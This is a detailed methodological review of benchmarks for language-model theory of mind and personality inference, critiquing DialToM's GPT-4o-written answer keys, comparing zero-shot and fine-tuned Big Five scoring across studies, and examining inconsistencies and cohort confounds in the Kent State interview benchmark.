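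*Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (2025), co-written by Maarten Sap of the Social IQa team, calls for a user-centred perspective. To a user, it matters less whether a model can explain Leo's surprise than whether it notices that the user wrongly believes a file has been saved. Testing this would require recording what real users believed and whether the model helped them. User satisfaction alone would be a poor measure, because people may also like a model that flatters them or doesn't correct their mistaken beliefs.

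### DialToM's real conversations

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) replaced invented stories with excerpts from real counselling sessions, emotional-support chats and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each excerpt, a model must pick the correct one of four descriptions of a speaker's belief, and do the same for the speaker's desire, intention, emotion, knowledge and trust in the other person.

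GPT-4o wrote all the answer options, including those counted as correct. The researchers told it to imagine being the speaker and to give its most accurate answer first, followed by three wrong but confusing ones. Twenty-two professional checkers reviewed a sample of the questions, and the tests used 999 of the 1,200 mental-state questions they checked.

Nine Mechanical Turk workers wrote a separate set of mental-state descriptions for 300 excerpts in their own words. These descriptions serve only for comparison and don't affect a model's score. The researchers chose workers who had a Master's qualification, came from predominantly English-speaking Western countries and had scored at least 80% on a trial version of the multiple-choice task. If GPT-4o's answers were also the key in that trial, the screening favoured people who read conversations as GPT-4o does.

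The forecasting task is the main addition. The model receives the six correct descriptions but not the conversation, and must pick the real continuation from four options, three of them written by GPT-4o. Yadav and colleagues withheld the conversation so that models couldn't choose by matching its topic or wording. The table shows the range of scores across the three kinds of conversation.

| | Choosing the mental state | Choosing the continuation |
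|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 97–99% | 10–12% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% |
| Crowd workers | 24–32% | Not tested |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that most of the 14 models they tested can identify mental states but can't use them to forecast behaviour. But a model with no forecasting ability should score about 25%, and many scored far lower. Those models must have systematically chosen the false continuations written by GPT-4o, perhaps because these often fit a tidy list of mental states better than real dialogue does.

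One of the published examples supports this explanation. The profile describes someone who is exhausted by an ex-partner's messages and intends to consider blocking them. In the real continuation, a supporter suggests sending a formal letter by certified mail, and the person likes the idea. The other three options are to document each incident, see a professional or find a support group. Nothing in the profile points to the letter, and none of the four options mentions blocking.

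The professional checkers also found the forecasting questions difficult, and only 523 of the 1,000 they reviewed passed the agreement threshold. To show that the remaining questions are fair, the researchers report that a professional counsellor answered all 20 in a sample correctly. One of the researchers and Gemini 3 Pro each got 16 right. But all 20 came from counselling sessions, where the checkers' disagreements had already removed two-thirds of the questions. A counsellor might also recognise how real clients talk.

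Gemini 3 Pro could have used the same clue, but a further test suggests that it didn't rely on style alone. When the researchers changed the profile to contradict the real continuation and added the option "none of the above", Gemini chose that option 80–95% of the time. However, Mistral 24B, which scored under 8% on the original task, chose it at least 97% of the time, so the test is limited evidence of forecasting ability.

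Three crowd workers answered each of 900 mental-state questions, and they did about as well as guessing. Yet when at least two of them were wrong, usually all three were, and they almost always chose the same wrong option. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to convincing false answers. That is hard to believe of questions like one of their examples, in which a man has just agreed to donate $1 and the correct answer is that he will donate $1. Showing workers the options in a different order from the answer key would produce much the same pattern. The paper reports no such error, but until someone explains the pattern, the scores are not good evidence that models read these conversations better than people do.

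The mental-state labels would be GPT-4o's interpretations even if the human comparison were flawless. The checkers could confirm that an answer suited the conversation, but not what the client felt or whether the client trusted the counsellor. When Gemini 3 Pro rated how similar models' own descriptions were to the crowd workers', GPT-5's averaged 5.3 out of 9, although GPT-5 had chosen GPT-4o's answer more than 90% of the time. Intentions would be the easiest label to check independently, for example by comparing "I will donate $1" with the amount the person finally gave to the charity.

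## Why results change with the kind of text

The conversations in DialToM are real, but a model that interprets them well might still misinterpret office emails. Results in personality research also vary with the kind of text. When models infer personality without being trained for the task, the average correlation between their estimates and people's own questionnaire answers is just over 0.1 for one set of group discussions and above 0.4 for chats designed to draw out traits.

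### What ecological validity means

Ecological validity is how well a test's people, texts and tasks represent those to which its result will be applied. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term, instead used it for the correlation between a cue that an observer can perceive and the thing it indicates, as *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* explains.

*The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* illustrates Brunswik's "lens model" with an observer who judges another person's age. Grey hair, for instance, has high ecological validity if it correlates strongly with age. Its correlation with the observer's judgements is called cue utilisation, and the match between those judgements and people's real ages is called achievement. If the judgements are related to age only through this one cue, then

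achievement = ecological validity × cue utilisation

A model's extraversion ratings might correlate at 0.80 with how often people mention others, and be related to actual extraversion only through those mentions. If mentions correlate with extraversion at 0.40 in Facebook posts, the ratings will correlate with extraversion at 0.32. In a meeting about a shared task, everyone has to mention the others, so mentions might correlate with extraversion at only 0.10. The ratings would then correlate with extraversion at 0.08, even though the model rates both kinds of text in the same way.

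The modern sense of "ecological validity" is broader and concerns the whole study. *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings* divides it into three requirements: the participants should represent the population of interest, the conditions should represent real ones, and the task should use mental processes similar to those used in real life.

Genuine text can still have low ecological validity if the people, situation or task differ from those in the intended use. Suppose an employer wants to judge applicants' conscientiousness from job interviews. The Essays collection contains real writing, but by psychology students. The applicants' own Facebook posts would come from the right people but the wrong situation, since they weren't trying to get a job when they wrote them. Even a benchmark of real interviews could set the wrong task, such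 as sorting people into high and low when the employer needs to rank five good candidates. An artificial exercise, however, can have high ecological validity if the employer will use that same exercise.

*Keep it real* also describes Brunswik's accusation that psychologists apply a double standard. They sample people so that they can generalise to a population, but they rarely sample situations in the same way. A benchmark with Facebook posts by 1,000 people has a large sample of people but only one situation. Adding another 1,000 users would make the result for Facebook more precise, but it would not show whether that result holds for email.

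### The same kind of label with different text

All the studies compared here use people's own test answers as the criterion, so the labels differ much less than the texts do.

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) used the original myPersonality data from 1,000 adults who had each answered 100 items from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of questionnaire statements. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated each person's latest 200 status updates, about 3,400 words in all, in batches of 20. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the questionnaire scores. Later researchers still compare their results with this figure, although both models are now outdated.

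Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o two years of Facebook activity from 1,214 Italian users. They averaged ten ratings per model for each year. The combined ratings correlated with a ten-item questionnaire at 0.13 to 0.23, or 0.18 to 0.31 after correction for the questionnaire's measurement error.

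They also compared the models' errors with those of random guesses, a very easy standard to beat. For conscientiousness, the mean squared error was 5.22 for the models and 6.26 for random guesses between 1 and 7. The error of random guesses equals the error of always answering 4 plus the variance of the guesses, which is at least 3. Always answering 4 would therefore have given an error of 3.26 or less, well below the models' 5.22.

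Group discussions gave even lower correlations. *From Tasks to Traits* (2026) used recordings of 363 people in brief online discussions, like those employers use in assessment centres to evaluate candidates. Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings of the transcripts correlated with the participants' trait tests at 0.07 to 0.20 (0.20 for intelligence). Trained raters judged 100 of the same transcripts, with four raters for each, and for most traits their ratings agreed with the tests even less than Gemini's did. The discussions probably contained few clues to these traits.

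A different spoken task gave good results only for extraversion. Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, showed a picture of numbered characters to 374 people, mostly young workers, during workplace training. Participants said which character was most like them at work, with family and with friends, and then which they liked most and least. They had completed the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, about a day earlier. GPT-5.4's ratings of the transcripts correlated with their questionnaire scores at 0.46 for extraversion but at no more than 0.18 for any other trait. The first three questions ask people to place themselves in a social scene, which lets them describe how outgoing they are but gives them little reason to mention, say, an interest in art.

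Without training, models' personality ratings correlated most highly with questionnaire scores when people were asked about the traits themselves. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short chats with each of 33 people, using four opening questions for each Big Five trait. A separate scoring step rated the transcripts, and the ratings correlated with a 50-item IPIP questionnaire at 0.38 to 0.58. One extraversion question was whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after a long, exhausting day. The answer is close to a questionnaire response in the person's own words, so the study partly tests whether a model can turn one self-report into another.

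Participants rated the chat profile and the questionnaire profile each about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, on average. The two profiles often disagreed, so these ratings are weak evidence that either was right.

Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, used interviews in which about 1,400 adults aged 55 to 64 told their life stories, in around 2,500 words on average. They trained a model to predict scores on a 240-item questionnaire, using some participants' interviews and scores, and tested it on the rest, rather than using zero-shot scoring. R² ranged from 0.30 to 0.52, which implies correlations of at least 0.55 to 0.72. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of guessing the average for everyone.

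However, some of their comparison figures are inconsistent. The questionnaire scores were standardised, so R² should be close to 1 minus the mean squared error, but one alternative model has an error of 1.90 and an R² of 0.01. The main model's figures are consistent with each other, but another team needs to repeat the result.

The correlations in the table are not corrected for measurement error. Those for life narratives are the minimum that R² implies.

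| Text and study | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Facebook posts, GPT-4 (Peters and Matz) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Two years of Facebook, two models (Marengo and colleagues) | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Group discussions (*From Tasks to Traits*) | 0.12–0.16 | 0.12–0.16 | 0.07–0.11 | 0.07–0.11 | 0.20 |
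| Picture task, GPT-5.4 (Yang and Li) | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Guided chat (Matšenas and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Life narratives, trained model (Hussain and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

An average over the five traits can hide large differences between them. GPT-5.4 averages 0.20 on the picture task, but its estimates of conscientiousness there are almost uninformative.

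### Diaries and streams of thought

The strongest evidence for zero-shot scoring is *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, by Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in March 2026. Some participants recorded whatever was on their minds, and others kept short daily video diaries. Seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMa, read the resulting text and answered personality questions about each participant as if they were that person.

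The models' Big Five scores agreed with people's self-reports about as well as, or better than, several established measures do: ratings by other people, brief surveys that people answer repeatedly in daily life, and machine-learning models built to predict personality. Results differed between the seven models, and the average of their scores agreed with the self-reports best.

Averaging helps because some of each model's errors are its own. If k models each correlate at r with the questionnaire and at c with one another, their average correlates with the questionnaire at

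r / √[(1 + (k − 1)c) / k]

With seven models, an r of 0.30 and a c of 0.70, the result is 0.35, and an unlimited number of models would raise it to only 0.36. The gain from combining models was also small in the Facebook data of Marengo and colleagues, where the two models correlated with self-reported extraversion at 0.21 and 0.22 separately and at 0.23 together.

Wright and colleagues also found that the scores were related to people's daily emotions, stress and social behaviour, and to whether they had received a mental-health diagnosis or sought treatment. Cronbach and Meehl would count these relationships as evidence of validity beyond agreement with a Big Five questionnaire. Some of them may be quite direct, though. If a person describes a panic attack in a diary, the model has evidence of a likely diagnosis, whatever the person's general level of neuroticism.

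The University of Michigan press release *Say what's on your mind* says that the models often matched people's self-ratings better than friends or family do, but it acknowledges that the study did not test this directly. The comparison must therefore be with agreement found in other studies, which varies widely. In the Czech study of letters, partners' ratings correlated with the writers' own at 0.20 for agreeableness and 0.70 for extraversion. Peters and Matz had ratings by Facebook friends for 68 of their users, and these correlated with the users' own scores at 0.30 on average. A model could match self-ratings better than the Facebook friends did and still be far less accurate than a partner on extraversion.

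In a follow-up, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) used the same diary sample to study mental-health symptoms. The 108 participants each recorded about 15 diaries of around 120 words, so the models had roughly 1,800 words per person. Participants described the most significant event of the day, which left the topic open, but they were also asked directly who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. Those details are good sources of evidence about extraversion and neuroticism.

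Six models scored the diaries for five kinds of symptom, such as negative emotion and detachment from other people, rather than for the Big Five traits. When the researchers compared one person with another, the models' averaged ratings correlated with daily self-reports at a mean of 0.42, ranging from 0.32 to 0.61 across the five. When they compared a person's better and worse days, the mean was 0.28. These figures come from a statistical model that estimates each person's underlying average from all their days, which removes some of the noise that lowers ordinary correlations. Because people completed the self-reports on the days they recorded the diaries, both often described the same events.

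Other research suggests that training would have improved on zero-shot scoring. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of scoring a large set of written answers. Scores from fine-tuned language models agreed most with self-reports and zero-shot scores agreed least, although every method showed some validity.

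The two studies are compatible, because zero-shot scoring can do well by the standards of earlier research and still be the weakest method available for a particular set of answers. Chawota and colleagues have the better evidence on whether training helps, because they applied the competing methods to the same people's words. When a new model's correlation is compared with an older program's published figure, the difference may also come from the people, texts and questionnaires.

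### What could explain the differences

Results may depend on whether the questions draw out the trait, and this explanation has the most direct support. Chawota and colleagues compared prompts written to elicit particular traits with generic ones. Answers to the trait-specific prompts contained more relevant information, and scores based on them agreed better with self-reports. This is consistent with the results from the guided chats, where every trait had its own questions, and the picture task, where only extraversion was easy to express.

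The same researchers also trained models to predict readers' evaluations of the answers, with an average correlation of 0.83. In Brunswik's terms, the models had learned to use the cues much as the readers did. Agreement with questionnaires is lower, probably in large part because the cues in a short answer are only loosely related to how people describe themselves in general. A better question can strengthen that relationship in a way that better reading of the answers can't.

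An employer who can choose the questions should take advantage of this. The results then apply to interviews that use those questions, but they give little reason to expect the same accuracy from emails or meeting transcripts.

The results from Wright's spoken streams of thought are harder to explain this way, because nobody asked the speakers about their traits. The Essays collection consists of written streams of thought, and results on it have been modest. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, gave GPT-4o 2,347 of these essays and the tweets of 294 people. Their best correlations were between 0.25 and 0.29. Speech may reveal more than writing, or the difference may come from something else, such as the models or the people.

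Text length matters when there is very little text. As Piastra and Catellani reduced the number of tweets per person, GPT-4o's correlations fell towards zero for all five traits, while its stated confidence stayed fairly high. Hussain and colleagues found an R² for extraversion of 0.35 in interviews under 1,500 words, 0.59 in interviews of 1,500 to 3,500 words, and 0.62 in longer ones. People who tell longer stories may also differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that extra text soon stops helping much. Peters and Matz likewise found that most correlations were close to their maximum well before the models had been given all 200 posts.

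Text length can't account for the differences between the studies. The diaries had about half as many words per person as Peters and Matz's Facebook posts. The interviews Zhu and colleagues used averaged almost 3,000 words, yet zero-shot prompting did poorly on them. The picture-task answers were much shorter, around 780 Chinese characters in all, but produced a higher correlation for extraversion than either set of Facebook posts.

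The Facebook data can also be used to estimate roughly what unlimited text could achieve. In the study by Marengo and colleagues, the models' extraversion ratings from the two years correlated at 0.57. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, the two-year average therefore has a reliability of 2 × 0.57 / (1 + 0.57), or about 0.73. If the remaining variation is random, unlimited similar posts would raise the correlation with the questionnaire from 0.23 to only 0.27 (0.23 / √0.73).

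Questionnaire quality explains part of the gap between the two Facebook studies. The ten-item questionnaire had internal consistencies between 0.32 and 0.70. Correcting for this raises the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.25, more than half of the way to the 0.29 that Peters and Matz found with 100 items. But the picture task used a reliable questionnaire, with internal consistencies of 0.82 to 0.89, so correction would raise GPT-5.4's correlation for conscientiousness only from 0.09 to about 0.10.

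The age of the models doesn't fully explain the low results either. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the table, had a lower average on the picture task than GPT-3.5's 0.27 on Facebook posts. How researchers use a model can matter more. When Yang and Li had DeepSeek 3.2 rate the same transcripts directly, its ratings of conscientiousness correlated with the questionnaire at 0.04. They then had it extract specific evidence from each answer and trained a statistical program to combine that evidence into a score, which raised the correlation to 0.29. The answers therefore contained information about conscientiousness that the direct ratings didn't capture. The second method added both training and a more careful reading, so the comparison doesn't show which of them raised the correlation.

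A correlation can change with who is in the study, even when the model is equally accurate for everyone. The diary researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with and without a history of mental-health treatment, so neuroticism probably varied more in their sample than it does in the general population. If the true correlation in the population is 0.40 and the standard deviation of neuroticism is 1.25 times as large in the sample as in the population, the expected correlation in the sample is 0.48.

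Workplace training may have the opposite effect, because people there have reasons to seem dependable and calm. Only 7% of the picture-task participants had high neuroticism scores. The spoken answers also seem guarded, or GPT-5.4's ratings were too high. The 38 participants who described themselves as least agreeable averaged 2.4 on the questionnaire's nine-point scale, but GPT-5.4 gave them an average of 6.8. People might speak more frankly in a private diary.

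Peters and Matz tested for demographic differences and found that GPT-4's estimates were further from men's self-reports than from women's on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. The correlations between estimates and self-reports did not differ significantly between the two groups. A model can therefore rank men as well as it ranks women while placing one group too high or too low, which would matter to an employer comparing men with women. *From Tasks to Traits* reports that its model's ratings would disadvantage applicants of one gender, and concludes that they are not good enough to be the only basis for selecting people.

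Small samples make the highest zero-shot results uncertain. The guided chat study had 33 people, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.77 for its extraversion correlation of 0.58, and from 0.04 to 0.64 for its agreeableness correlation of 0.38. With that few people, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so if researchers or journals are less likely to publish non-significant results, published small studies will tend to overstate the true correlation. The guided chat's interval overlaps with the Facebook result for every trait, so its advantage could be smaller than it looks. Wright and colleagues had just over 160 people across both samples, so if 108 kept diaries, only 50 or 60 recorded streams of thought.

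The low results are unlikely to be due to chance, since 363 people took part in the group discussions and 1,214 in the two-year Facebook study. Chance doesn't explain the benefit of trait-specific questions either, because Chawota's sample was large.

To separate the remaining explanations, researchers would need several kinds of text from the same people, scored by the same model against the same questionnaire. Piastra and Catellani used the same model and prompt for essays and tweets, but the tweets came from different people, who had completed the BFI-10 instead of the longer questionnaires that most of the essay writers took. The Czech researchers collected four kinds of letter from each person, but they tested only GPT-3.5, and its correlations were too close to zero for a comparison between the letters to show much.

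## Interviews paired with self-reports: the Kent State benchmark

A team at Kent State University built a benchmark by interviewing people and having them fill in a questionnaire in the same session. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, presented it as a remedy for earlier research that relied on synthetic text or on social media posts labelled by crowd workers. Using the same interviews, the team has since reported that models given only a prompt barely predicted anyone's scores, while a model trained on some of the interviews predicted two of the five traits remarkably well.

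### The people and the questions

The benchmark pools interviews from five earlier studies of how people adjust to stress. It includes 103 firefighters, 61 people with multiple sclerosis, 254 adults who had been through an injury or traumatic event, 84 first-year college students and 53 other adults from the community. Of these 555 people, 518 answered every BFI-10 item. They were almost evenly split between men and women, and their average age was 39.

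Interviewers asked three to five questions and let people talk for up to three minutes on each. Everyone began by describing the previous day, but the later questions differed between the five studies. Firefighters talked about being a firefighter, how they coped with the work, a frightening event and a good one. One replied, "Being a firefighter has been a challenging and amazing experience." In the July 2025 preprint, this answer appears under the general heading "Recent difficult experience". Zhu and colleagues did not publish a version of the firefighters' questions that mentions the job until October 2026.

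The transcripts range from 387 to 7,143 words, with a median of 2,292. They contain real speech by people whose questionnaire scores are known, which few of the benchmarks in earlier sections include. But the interviews and questionnaires came from the same session, so a bad day could affect both what people said and how they rated themselves. That would raise the agreement between transcripts and scores without making either a better guide to a lasting trait.

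### What prompted models achieved in 2025

Zhu, Jin and Coifman's *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (January 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 102 people. These were probably the firefighters, since 94% were men and all had answered the same five questions. Correlations between the models' trait ratings and the BFI-10 scores ranged from −0.09 to 0.19.

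The researchers put more weight on the mean difference, the gap between a model's average rating and people's average self-rating. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this measure. For "is relaxed, handles stress well", GPT-4o mini had a mean difference of exactly zero among the 23 people with depressive symptoms, which the researchers call "perfect alignment". Across all 102 people, the correlation between the model's ratings and the self-ratings on that item was −0.22.

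The January paper also concludes that models do better if they first answer the ten BFI-10 items and a program then calculates the trait scores from their answers. The extraversion figures behind this conclusion seem to contain a scoring error. The published item scores imply that average extraversion differed from the self-reports by 0.17 points for GPT-4o and 0.57 for GPT-4o mini, but the paper gives 0.60 and 0.25. Reverse-scoring "is reserved" in people's answers but not in the models' would explain both published figures. The totals for the other four traits follow correctly from the items.

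The July preprint covered all 518 people and tested GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 mini had the highest correlation for any item, 0.27 on "tends to be lazy". It also had the highest for a whole trait, 0.25 on conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait. In December, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) added GPT-5 mini, and the highest correlations stayed the same.

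The team also sorted scores into low, moderate and high. Kappa never rose above 0.11, so the models' categories matched the self-reported ones hardly more often than chance would predict. With one prompt, Llama was within one category of the self-report for every person on three traits, but it had given mostly moderate scores, which can never be more than one category off.

The models' ratings were much more repeatable than accurate. The researchers ran one model three times on 50 of the interviews, shuffling the order of the text, and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated ratings are identical. It ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 across the five traits and was highest for conscientiousness. The model is GPT-4o mini in the July version but GPT-4.1 mini in the December version, although the figures are identical.

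Different models' ratings also agreed with one another. For neuroticism, the intraclass correlation between three models was 0.76, even though none of their ratings correlated above 0.15 with people's self-reports. The models' ratings must have reflected a shared cue in the interviews, such as how upsetting the events were, that had little to do with the speakers' own scores.

The team found little benefit from telling models to reason step by step before giving a score. That comparison is weak evidence, at least in the July version, because the prompt labelled "zero-shot" also asks for step-by-step reasoning, in nearly the same words. Longer transcripts helped only up to a point. Correlations were mostly below 0.06 when a model read just the first 100 words, which would usually cover only part of the previous day. They were highest with the first 1,000 words and slightly lower with the full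 interview.

### Why the prompted scores were so low

One of the team's explanations is that models mistake a passing state for a trait. In their example, a participant, probably a student, described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends. The model rated this person 4.5 for extraversion, but the self-report was 2.0. The party message could mislead a model in the same way. The model also rated the participant as conscientious because of completed assignments but overlooked mentions of waking up late and feeling disorganised.

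The researchers chose this single case, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. The interview questions make these mistakes likely because they ask about particular days and events rather than what people usually do. But the diaries that Wright and colleagues used were also about daily events, and models scored those much more successfully.

Measurement error in the BFI-10 is another possible cause. Its internal consistency (alpha) in these data ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this lowered the correlations, and it must have, but not by much. GPT-5 mini's best correlation in October 2026 was 0.158, for conscientiousness, and correcting for an alpha of 0.69 raises it only to 0.19. For measurement error to reduce a true correlation of 0.60 to 0.158, the questionnaire's reliability would have to be (0.158 / 0.60)², or about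 0.07.

Random error also can't turn a positive relationship into a negative one, except by chance. GPT-5 mini's extraversion ratings correlated with the self-reports at −0.092, which is small but statistically significant with 518 people. If questionnaire error had made the self-reports unpredictable, no other method could have predicted them well either.

For the January and December papers, the team deleted common English words ("stop words") from the transcripts, which may have removed useful evidence. The standard list in NLTK, the software they used in December, includes "I", "my" and "not". "I was not nervous about it" would become "nervous", which suggests the opposite. However, for the October 2026 tests of prompted models, the team kept the transcripts in conversational form, with the interviewers' questions included. GPT-5 mini still did badly, so the deleted words can't be the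 main reason for the low scores.

GPT-5 mini's ratings were also at the wrong level. Its mean absolute error was above 1.4 points for both conscientiousness and agreeableness. Giving everyone the sample average would have produced errors of at most 1.30 and 1.13, the standard deviations of the two traits. All the prompted models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones might do better. But GPT-5 mini is newer than GPT-4.1 mini and did worse on conscientiousness, so these results give no sign that newer models alone would solve the problem.

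### The strong results after training

For the October 2026 paper, the team also trained models on the interviews. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini twice with the same settings, continuing its training on transcripts and the matching BFI-10 scores. They also used ridge regression, a simple statistical method, to predict the five traits from embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent a text's content.

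| Trait | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | Largest embedding model | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.69, 0.72 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.42, 0.40 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.25 | 0.39, 0.17 |
| Openness | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.09, −0.14 |

The researchers conclude that models need training on validated scores to connect what people say with their traits. The improvement from training is large. Without it, GPT-4.1 mini reached only 0.25 for conscientiousness and 0.13 for agreeableness in the 2025 tests.

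The fine-tuned results rest on a single split of the data, with 414 people for training and about 104 for testing. The 95% interval is roughly 0.61 to 0.80 for the correlation of 0.718 and 0.50 to 0.73 for the correlation of 0.631, so chance in who was tested doesn't explain the high scores. These intervals don't account for the variation a different training set would cause. The result for extraversion fell from 0.39 to 0.17 between two runs that were meant to be identical, which shows how much the training process alone can change a result.

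The correlations are surprisingly high compared with how consistently people answer the same questionnaire twice. Rammstedt and colleagues had German adults complete the BFI-10 twice, several weeks apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.59 for conscientiousness and 0.50 for agreeableness. In an earlier German student sample, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.58. The fine-tuned model therefore predicted agreeableness scores from an interview better than people's own earlier answers did in either sample. Some of this could be because participants did the interview and questionnaire in one session, or because scores in the Kent State data are spread unusually widely. The model may also have learned to recognise which of the five studies each person came from.

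### What a model could learn from the cohort alone

Recognising someone's cohort should be easy, since firefighters talk about fires and people with multiple sclerosis are likely to mention their illness. If the cohorts also differ in their average scores, a program can make useful predictions without learning anything about how personality affects speech.

Suppose a program gives every person the average score of their cohort. Let B be the variance between the cohort averages and T the total variance of the scores. People's deviations from their own cohort's average cancel out within each cohort, so the covariance between the program's guesses and the real scores is simply B. The correlation is then

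r = B / (√B × √T) = √(B/T)

Differences between cohorts would have to account for 52% of the variance in conscientiousness to reach 0.718 this way, and 40% of the variance in agreeableness to reach 0.631.

The team hasn't published the average scores of each cohort, but a simple case shows how large the differences would have to be. Suppose the adults recruited after an injury or trauma, who make up 46% of the 555, differ from everyone else in conscientiousness, and the other four cohorts have the same average. The standard deviation for conscientiousness is 1.30, so T is 1.69 and B is 0.46 × 0.54 × the square of the gap. If a model also predicts differences between people within a cohort, with a correlation of w, and combines the two kinds of information in the best way, then

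r² = B/T + (1 − B/T) × w²

| Gap between the trauma cohort and the rest | Correlation from knowing only the cohort | w needed for a total of 0.718 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 point | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 points | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 1.87 points | 0.72 | About 0 |

A gap of nearly two points on a five-point scale would be extraordinary, so cohort differences probably don't explain the whole result unless something else is unusual about the scores. But a smaller gap could still make the model look considerably better at telling firefighters apart than it is. An employer comparing firefighters would need to know w, which the published correlation doesn't show.

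A test with different amounts of training data gives this explanation some support. The team trained ridge regression on embeddings from 82, 165, 248, 331 and 414 people, using the same test group each time. The average correlation across the five traits was 0.31 with 82 people and 0.27 with all 414. For conscientiousness, it fell from 0.58 to 0.48. A program usually needs many examples to learn subtle signs of a trait, but not to distinguish five topics of conversation. A random 82 people would include about 15 firefighters and 12 students, probably enough for a program to recognise each group.

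The researchers' other explanation is that the regression may have fitted the larger training sets badly because they kept its penalty on large weights fixed instead of tuning it. This is plausible, since each text is represented by 1,536 numbers and there were at most 414 people to learn from. The fine-tuned model used a different method and might have kept improving with more data.

A comparison of the January 2025 sample with the pooled data also hints that cohorts differ. Among the 102 probable firefighters, the average self-report for conscientiousness was only 0.35 points from GPT-4o's average rating. In the pooled data, the 2025 models rated far more people as highly conscientious than rated themselves that way. Firefighters may therefore have scored well above the other cohorts, but the evidence is weak because the models and prompts differed.

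### An earlier version with low correlations

The strong results also conflict with an earlier version of the same study. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, September 2025) reported that every correlation was below 0.26, including those from trained models. The team submitted the manuscript to a journal that November, and the revised version became the October 2026 paper.

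The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini was new in the revision, so its high scores don't contradict anything in the preprint. The embedding results are harder to reconcile. Both versions used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small with ridge regression and held out 20% of the people for testing. Yet Zhu and colleagues reported correlations of 0.07 for conscientiousness and 0.12 for agreeableness in the preprint, and 0.48 and 0.45 in the published paper.

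The published paper doesn't explain the change. Some other results are the same in both versions to three decimal places. For example, both versions report correlations of 0.143 for conscientiousness, 0.172 for agreeableness and 0.232 for neuroticism for a trained version of RoBERTa, an older language model, with one setting. So the questionnaire scores probably didn't change. The team may have prepared the text differently for the embeddings, divided the people differently, or corrected a mistake.

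The low September results are also a problem for the idea that the later model simply recognised cohorts. Embeddings represent topics well, so they should have separated firefighters from people with multiple sclerosis in September too. If cohort averages differed enough to produce a correlation of 0.48, the earlier program should have detected much of that difference. A mismatch between transcripts and scores in September could have hidden it, but there is no direct evidence of one. Because apparently the same method gave two such different results, the strong correlations need to be repeated independently before anyone relies on them.

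### Scores that differ from the norms

The Kent State questionnaire scores are unusual. The table compares them with the BFI-10 averages that Rammstedt and colleagues published for a representative sample of 1,134 German adults. Standard deviations are in parentheses.

| Trait | Kent State | German adults | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 2.74 (1.30) | 4.15 (0.79) | −1.41 |
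| Agreeableness | 2.63 (1.13) | 3.45 (0.80) | −0.82 |
| Neuroticism | 2.93 (1.23) | 2.42 (0.88) | +0.51 |
| Extraversion | 3.03 (1.09) | 3.47 (0.95) | −0.44 |
| Openness | 3.35 (0.63) | 3.41 (0.93) | −0.06 |

German adults aren't an ideal comparison group for Americans taking part in stress studies. People who are ill or recovering from trauma may well describe themselves as more nervous and less organised. Still, a 1.41-point difference in conscientiousness is large, and it is not obvious why a group that includes firefighters and college students would score so low.

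In the 2025 results, the models rated nearly 400 people high in conscientiousness, while only about 100 had rated themselves that way. The researchers treat this as a bias in the models, but the average German adult scores above 4 on this trait, so the models' ratings were closer to how people usually describe themselves than the sample's own scores were.

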